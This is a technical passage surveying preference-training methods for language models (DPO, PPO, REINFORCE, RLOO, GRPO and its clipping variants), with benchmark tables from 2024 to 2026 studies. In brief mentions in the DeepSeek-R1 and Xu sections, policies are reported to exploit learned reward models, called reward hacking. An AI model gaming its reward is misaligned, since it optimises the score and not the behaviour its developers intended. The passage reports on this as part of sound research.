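Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first, GPT-2 with 774 million parameters had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs across all the methods, DPO had the best trade-off between reward and divergence, even against a version of PPO trained on the classifier's scores.

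The second task was to summarize Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

People who compared Reddit summaries from DPO and PPO chose DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when the prompt didn't mention length. Because the wording of the prompt changed which method won, a lead of a few points from an automated judge is weak evidence that one method is better.

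For dialogue, the researchers had no strong PPO model to compare with DPO. They tried a PPO-trained model from an outside source but could not get it to beat a 2.8-billion-parameter model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. DPO matched or beat best-of-128 sampling, which they used as a rough stand-in for PPO. The experiments were good evidence that DPO worked and was easy to use, but weaker evidence of how it compared with a carefully tuned PPO.

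Many developers adopted DPO because it was easy to use. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) name Zephyr, Mixtral-Instruct and Tülu 2 as strong open models trained with DPO. Several of these researchers worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which developed Tülu 2.

### What the equivalence does and does not promise

The reward model's loss assumes that people's choices follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues proved that writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict the preferences this model can express. DPO has the same optimum as a perfect reward model followed by perfect reinforcement learning if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network can represent the best policy, and unlimited comparisons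 cover every response.

Real datasets contain a few responses per prompt, often written by some other model. DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. In the worked example, log-ratios of −3 and −8 would give the same loss of 0.47 as +2 and −3, even though the preferred response would have become 20 times less likely than at the start of training. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not measure their quality.

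Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an extreme example with three possible responses. The reference model produces each of the first two half the time and never produces the third. The only comparison in the data prefers the first response to the second. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the lowest possible DPO loss, because it never produces the second. PPO would not learn that policy, because the KL penalty for producing the third response is infinite.

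Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so the KL penalty is never infinite. But PPO applies it to whatever the current policy generates, including responses that no labeller has seen. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, the reward model also overrated some unseen responses, and the penalty kept PPO from exploiting the error. DPO raised the probability of one such response from 0.11 to 0.23.

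Limited networks or limited data can also make one method outperform the other, and the better method is not always PPO. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method if the reward model is too simple to capture people's preferences but the policy can represent the best behaviour. This could matter for a system like InstructGPT, whose reward model was far smaller than its policy. If the policy is the weaker network, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and training DPO on fresh samples does not necessarily make it match the two-stage method.

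With limited data, a separate reward model can be much more efficient than DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which only $k$ of a response's $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, while a reward model designed to find a few important features can reduce it to about $(k \log d)/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, $d$ is 10,000 and $k \log d$ is about 92. This is one artificial task, but it shows that two methods with the same optimum can have different errors after training on the same data.

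### The 2024 replies

Xu and colleagues wanted to know why DPO did so well on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. They compared the methods on safety with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and on programming with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. They also tested *iterative DPO*, which generates new responses with the latest model, labels them and trains again.

| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness score | Introductory programming problems | Contest problems |
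| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 95.8% | −2.86 | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The programming figures allow five attempts at each introductory problem, and ten submissions picked from 1,000 programs for each contest problem.

DPO's safety result depended heavily on the data. When the starting model had not been trained on text like that in the preference dataset, 55.4% of DPO's answers were safe. First training the model to imitate the dataset's safe answers raised this to 71.8%, and removing pairs in which both responses had the same safety label raised it to 95.8%. Training on fresh samples closed the rest of the gap with PPO in safety, but not in helpfulness.

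PPO's results depended just as heavily on tuning. With a batch size of 64, it solved 18.0% of the introductory programming problems, far fewer than the model it started from. Rescaling the advantages in each batch raised this to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised it to 44.4%. A comparison using only the first of these settings would have shown iterative DPO solving almost twice as many problems as PPO.

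Ivison and colleagues found a much smaller difference. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model with each method on the same five datasets, using up to 60,908 pairs from each, and scored the models on 11 benchmarks. PPO was ahead by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may explain some of the gain.

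The choice of data mattered far more than the choice between DPO and PPO. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. With the best dataset, PPO reached 62.2, and a reward model of 70 billion parameters added another 0.6. A developer with a limited budget would have gained more from finding good preference data than from switching from DPO to PPO.

PPO did have one advantage over DPO, which trains on fixed pairs of responses. It can train on prompts that have no labelled responses. When Ivison and colleagues used prompts from the training set of a school mathematics benchmark and a large reward model, the share of correct answers rose from 46% to 62%.

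### Fixed data against fresh samples

More recent work has focused on the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with DPO and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. In the fixed-data version, the starting model generated all the responses. They also trained with GRPO, a descendant of PPO that doesn't use a value model. An automatic checker graded mathematics answers, and a reward model scored responses to general requests.

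| Training method | Mathematics problems correct | Win rate on general requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, fixed data | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, weights updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, weights updated every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO, weights updated every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement over ordinary DPO comes from training on fresh samples, though they can be somewhat out of date. DPO scored 58.9% on mathematics when the model generating the samples was updated only every 100 steps. The choice between DPO's loss and GRPO's made less difference. On another test of general requests, DPO scored higher with one version of GPT-4 as the judge, and GRPO scored higher with another. Clipping played no part in these results, because the researchers ran GRPO with one update per batch, where every probability ratio is 1.

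Iterative DPO had failed on Xu and colleagues' programming tasks even though test cases provided almost perfect labels, possibly because Xu's team used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response when the model could not solve a problem. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such prompts, so their model always learned from its own attempts.

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, also found an advantage for fresh samples, though a limited one. On school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% when trained with a form of GRPO, 54.4% when trained to imitate correct solutions, and 49.1% when trained with DPO. On harder mathematics problems, the same GRPO model lost its lead, and five training methods finished within 0.54 points of each other. Li also tested 19 modified versions of DPO's loss at that size, and none was significantly better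 than the original. At 7 billion parameters, DPO beat imitation by 83.9% to 76.4%, but Li did not run GRPO at that size.

The newest of these studies suggests that fresh data is only part of the explanation. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) gave DPO and iterative DPO the same initial preference comparisons. For iterative DPO, they trained a separate reward model on those comparisons and used it to label new responses. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, iterative DPO had an average win rate of 72.7% after three rounds, compared with 63.3% for DPO.

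They then trained a policy on the original pairs, without new responses, using the reward model's estimated probabilities alongside the labels. It reached 68.0%, about halfway between DPO and iterative DPO. The reward model had no extra information but learned more accurately from the same data. When Zhang and colleagues assigned preference labels at random, DPO's policy could memorize them but the reward model could not, which suggests that DPO is more prone to fitting noise.

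The usefulness of fresh samples also depends on the accuracy of their labels. When the researchers reversed 45% of the original preferences, iterative DPO's win rate fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for ordinary DPO.

DPO's simplicity therefore has a drawback, and much of it seems to come from giving up fresh samples and a separate reward model. Restoring both makes DPO much less convenient, though it still doesn't need a value model or clipping. It is less clear how much a value model and clipping would add, because Lanchantin and colleagues and Li tested GRPO instead of PPO with a value model.

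DPO remains a standard technique, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents it as one, alongside imitation and RLHF. Lambert describes current training as a combination of imitation, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks. In this combination, preference tuning mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, while reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks with checkable answers.

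## GRPO and the removal of the value model, 2024 to 2026

DPO removed reinforcement learning from preference training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) kept it but argued that training a language model this way requires few of PPO's components.

### The case for a simpler method

Their first argument was that a language model starts reinforcement learning with a better policy than a simulated robot does. The robot begins with random weights, and its gradients can be noisy enough to ruin the policy. PPO's value model reduces this noise but adds some error. A language model has already been through pretraining and imitation, so only a few tokens are plausible at each step. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the most likely token typically had about 60% of the probability once the response was under way, and the top 16 had over 90%. Ahmadian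 and colleagues therefore expected much less noise, and reducing it did not seem worth the added error.

The second argument is that the reward model scores only the finished response, and the environment adds no randomness between tokens. The whole response can therefore count as a single action, which removes the need to estimate the value of a partial response.

To test the first argument, they trained Llama with PPO on dialogue and varied $\lambda$, which controls how heavily the advantages depend on the value model. The reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1, where the dependence is weakest. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and switching it off made no meaningful difference.

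They then went back to REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm from 1992:

$$g = \big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the whole response, including the KL penalty, and the baseline $b$ is the average of all rewards so far in training. There is no value model, probability ratio or clipping.

A better baseline is possible if the model generates several responses to each prompt. *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out* (RLOO) compares each of $k$ responses with the average of the others:

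$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference text. Pythia is another language model, with 6.9 billion parameters.

| Method | Value model | Reddit summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | yes | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Policy gradient without clipping | yes | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
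| REINFORCE | no | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses | no | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| DPO | no | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

Ahmadian and colleagues report that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%. But the 20.3 figure comes from the policy gradient method that still has a value model, which beat PPO by 2.8 to 20.3 percentage points. REINFORCE without a value model beat PPO by 3.1 to 23.3 points.

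A poor PPO run probably explains part of the widest gap. On Llama, PPO's responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for REINFORCE and 61 for RLOO, and GPT-4 was told to pick the more helpful response. The researchers tried just two learning rates for PPO, whose results depend heavily on tuning. Their experiments are good evidence that a simpler method is enough for this kind of task, but weaker evidence that PPO is worse.

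### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar design in the same month, starting from PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model and keeps the clipped objective. According to the paper, the value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

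GRPO generates a group of $G$ responses to each prompt, scores them, and calculates each advantage from the group's own mean and standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage $A_i$. GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective, which it averages over the tokens of each response and then over the group. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

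Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and two answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and a wrong one has −0.58. RLOO instead subtracts the mean reward of the other seven answers, which is 1/7 for a correct answer and 2/7 for a wrong one, so the advantages are 0.86 and −0.29.

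| Correct answers out of 8 | GRPO, correct | GRPO, wrong | RLOO, correct | RLOO, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.57 | −0.57 |

If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing.

DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on school mathematics problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. DeepSeek updated the policy only once per batch, so clipping never applied, and the first published GRPO run was effectively REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL penalty.

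### Verifiable rewards and DeepSeek-R1

GRPO became popular through *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes two models trained to reason at length before answering. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Its rewards were verifiable. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran code against test cases, and checked that the response followed the required format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training.

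Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each. Responses were limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer and began to include checks of its own work and alternative approaches, although no training example had demonstrated these behaviors.

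Long responses make a value model less attractive. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the last prediction error in a 1,000-token response is scaled by about $10^{-22}$ in the first token's advantage, so that advantage depends on how well the value model can predict from the opening lines whether the answer will be right. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 avoids this problem, but the value model then serves only as a baseline, which can be replaced by the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt.

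Verifiable rewards also remove the need for a reward model. If the developers leave out the KL penalty as well, only the policy remains of PPO's four networks. The drawback is that the model must generate many responses to every question.

This kind of training is not RLHF, because it uses no human preferences. Preferences played a small part in training the second model, DeepSeek-R1 itself. Its last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used reward models for helpfulness and safety, since longer training on them risked reward hacking. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 comparisons judged by another DeepSeek model rather than by people.

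In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set the clipping limit to 10, where PPO normally uses 0.2. Clipping therefore removed a good action's gradient only when the ratio of its new probability to its old one exceeded 11. The lower limit became −9, and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative, so clipping never limited how far training could lower the probability of bad actions. DeepSeek called the clipping limit crucial and reported that a smaller one cut off the gradients of too many tokens, while a larger one could make training unstable.

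### Faults and repairs

Dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy questions more weight than they would have if training maximized the average reward. In the table above, GRPO's advantages are 1.75 times RLOO's when half the answers are correct, but 2.65 times when only one is. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and colleagues introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the division.

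A related problem is that GRPO averages over each response before averaging over the group. A token in a 1,000-token response has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response, so long wrong answers are penalized less per token. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) averages over all the tokens in the group instead. It also discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, as the formula in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) shows.

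DAPO's best-known change is to raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 while leaving the lower one at 0.2. With an upper limit of 0.2, a token at 80% probability can rise to 96% before its gradient vanishes, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This makes it hard for the model to learn an unusual but useful step, and its responses become more alike. Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that even with the higher limit, the rare token can reach only 1.28%, while the common one can reach 100%.

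They trace the problem to the ratio itself. The KL divergence from a change in one token's probability is roughly proportional to the old probability times $(r-1)^2$, so at the usual limit the 80% token contributes 80 times as much KL divergence as the 1% token. Their alternative makes the limit depend on the old probability, which lets the 1% token rise to 2.4% but the 80% token only to about 92%. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive similar variable limits from a chosen trust region.

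GSPO, which Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), uses one ratio for the whole response, to match the single reward:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays very close to 1 and needs a much tighter limit, such as 0.0004.

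GRPO's objective, like PPO's, has no lower bound when a bad action becomes more likely. Liu and Chen (2026), in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, argue that this problem is worse in GRPO because, without a value model, every token in a failed response counts as bad, including correct early steps. Two responses that differ only in their last token can give opposite advantages to all the tokens they share. *DeepSeekMath* also tested rewards for individual reasoning steps, which lessen the problem but require a model that can grade each step.

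Liu and Chen cap the ratio in all cases. They tested this on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 64 attempts at each problem from three mathematics competitions.

| Method | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 17.5% | 49.7% |
| DAPO | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| GSPO | 19.0% | 54.2% |
| Cap in all cases | 20.7% | 55.3% |

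GRPO made the model more reliable but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. The other methods avoided that loss.

With all four limits at 0.2, as in these experiments, Liu and Chen's objective is the same as PPO's without the minimum. That version did very badly on simulated robots in 2019, but language model training usually takes far fewer steps on each batch, so there may be less need to correct probabilities that have moved the wrong way.

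Small differences between these methods deserve caution. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained a language model on arithmetic problems with randomly assigned rewards. Over 16 runs on the same responses, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points from 13.5%, and one run reached 80.0%. A higher score after training therefore does not prove that the model learned from the reward, and a single run is weak evidence of which method is better.

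### Value models that still paid off

Some researchers still use a value model. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with ordinary PPO and verifiable rewards. The trained model outperformed DeepSeek's R1-Zero-style model of the same size on three benchmarks after about a tenth as many training steps. They set $\lambda$ to 1, as Ahmadian and colleagues' results would suggest, so the value model served only as a baseline.

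*VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a PPO-based method that relied more on the value model. It scored 60.4% on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where DAPO had scored 50% and DeepSeek's version 47%. Without separate pretraining for the value model, the score was only about 11%. VAPO also used DAPO's higher clipping limit and several other changes, so its lead cannot be attributed entirely to the value model. Still, the results show that a good value model can be worth the extra computing resources in long reasoning, and that a bad one can ruin training.

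### Does the ratio matter?

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, turned to the part of PPO that GRPO had kept. They separated two functions of the probability ratio, which are visible in the gradient for a single token:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = c_t\,A_t\,r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

The factor $r_t$ corrects for using data from an older policy. The factor $c_t$ applies the clipping. It is 0 when the ratio has passed the limit in the favoured direction and 1 otherwise.

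The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch contained eight responses to each of 128 prompts and was used for two updates, and training had no KL penalty. Removing the correction had almost no effect on GRPO over 300 steps, but removing the clipping made training unstable. DAPO and GSPO also remained stable without the correction.

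With only one update per batch, clipping never acts. Under this setup, GRPO improved at first and then collapsed within 800 steps as the policy drifted far from its starting point. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also deteriorated sharply late in its run.

Their replacement, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), uses only the current policy's probabilities. It skips any response whose tokens have an average log-probability above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 86%. The reason is that a small change $\delta$ in a probability $p$ produces a KL divergence of at least about

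$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same change counts about 13 times as much at a probability of 0.98 as at 0.5. Training collapsed within 100 steps when the researchers skipped responses at random instead. It also collapsed when they skipped only the successful high-probability responses, which suggests that penalizing tokens to which the model already assigns high probability is a major cause of the collapse.

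LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch and roughly matched GRPO on mathematics. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 26.0% with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO, and the smaller model averaged 34.0% and 33.0%. One pass through the training data took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, a 15% reduction. LGPO saves this time by not recalculating the old policy's probabilities, so it would save less in systems that already reuse the probabilities from text generation.

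These results seem to contradict those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who had removed clipping without harm. But Ahmadian and colleagues trained on dialogue with a learned reward and a KL coefficient of 0.1, whereas Zhang and colleagues used an automatic check and no KL penalty. The penalty kept Ahmadian and colleagues' policy near its starting point, so clipping was less necessary. The number of updates does not explain the difference, since both teams took two per batch in the experiments that removed clipping.

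The size of the advantages also affects stability. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, remained stable without clipping for 300 steps and finished with a reward of 0.73, against 0.74 with clipping. REINFORCE and RLOO also omit that division. DeepSeek's original GRPO run made one update per batch and did not collapse, though its KL coefficient was 40 times the one that failed on Countdown. Long training seems to require some restraint on the policy, but clipping is only one way to provide it. Zhang and colleagues tested models of at most 3 billion parameters, so the results could differ for larger ones.

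### Practice in 2026

Much of this work drops PPO's value model but keeps its clipping. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls clipping the ratio the dominant recipe for reinforcement learning with language models, and GRPO and most of its variants use it. The extra cap on bad actions with large ratios began in game-playing systems and is now the default in a widely used training framework, according to *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

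*Reasoning Curriculum*, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) all omit the KL penalty when training models on mathematics, and the first two say that this encourages exploration. Learning to reason may require large changes to the starting model, and an automatic check, unlike a learned reward, stays reliable after such changes.

Developers now also use clipping to handle a mismatch it was not designed for. They generate text with one piece of software and train with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same model, so the data come from a slightly different policy even before the first update. The usual remedy is to recalculate the old probabilities with the training software, but this sets the first ratio to exactly 1 and hides the discrepancy. Yao and colleagues instead limit the absolute change in a token's probability. A rise from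 0.001% to 0.1% gives a ratio of 100, far outside PPO's usual limits, even though it barely changes the policy. A fall from 99% to 80% stays within those limits but changes the policy a great deal.

Much of the 2026 research on clipping used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence of how companies train their largest models.
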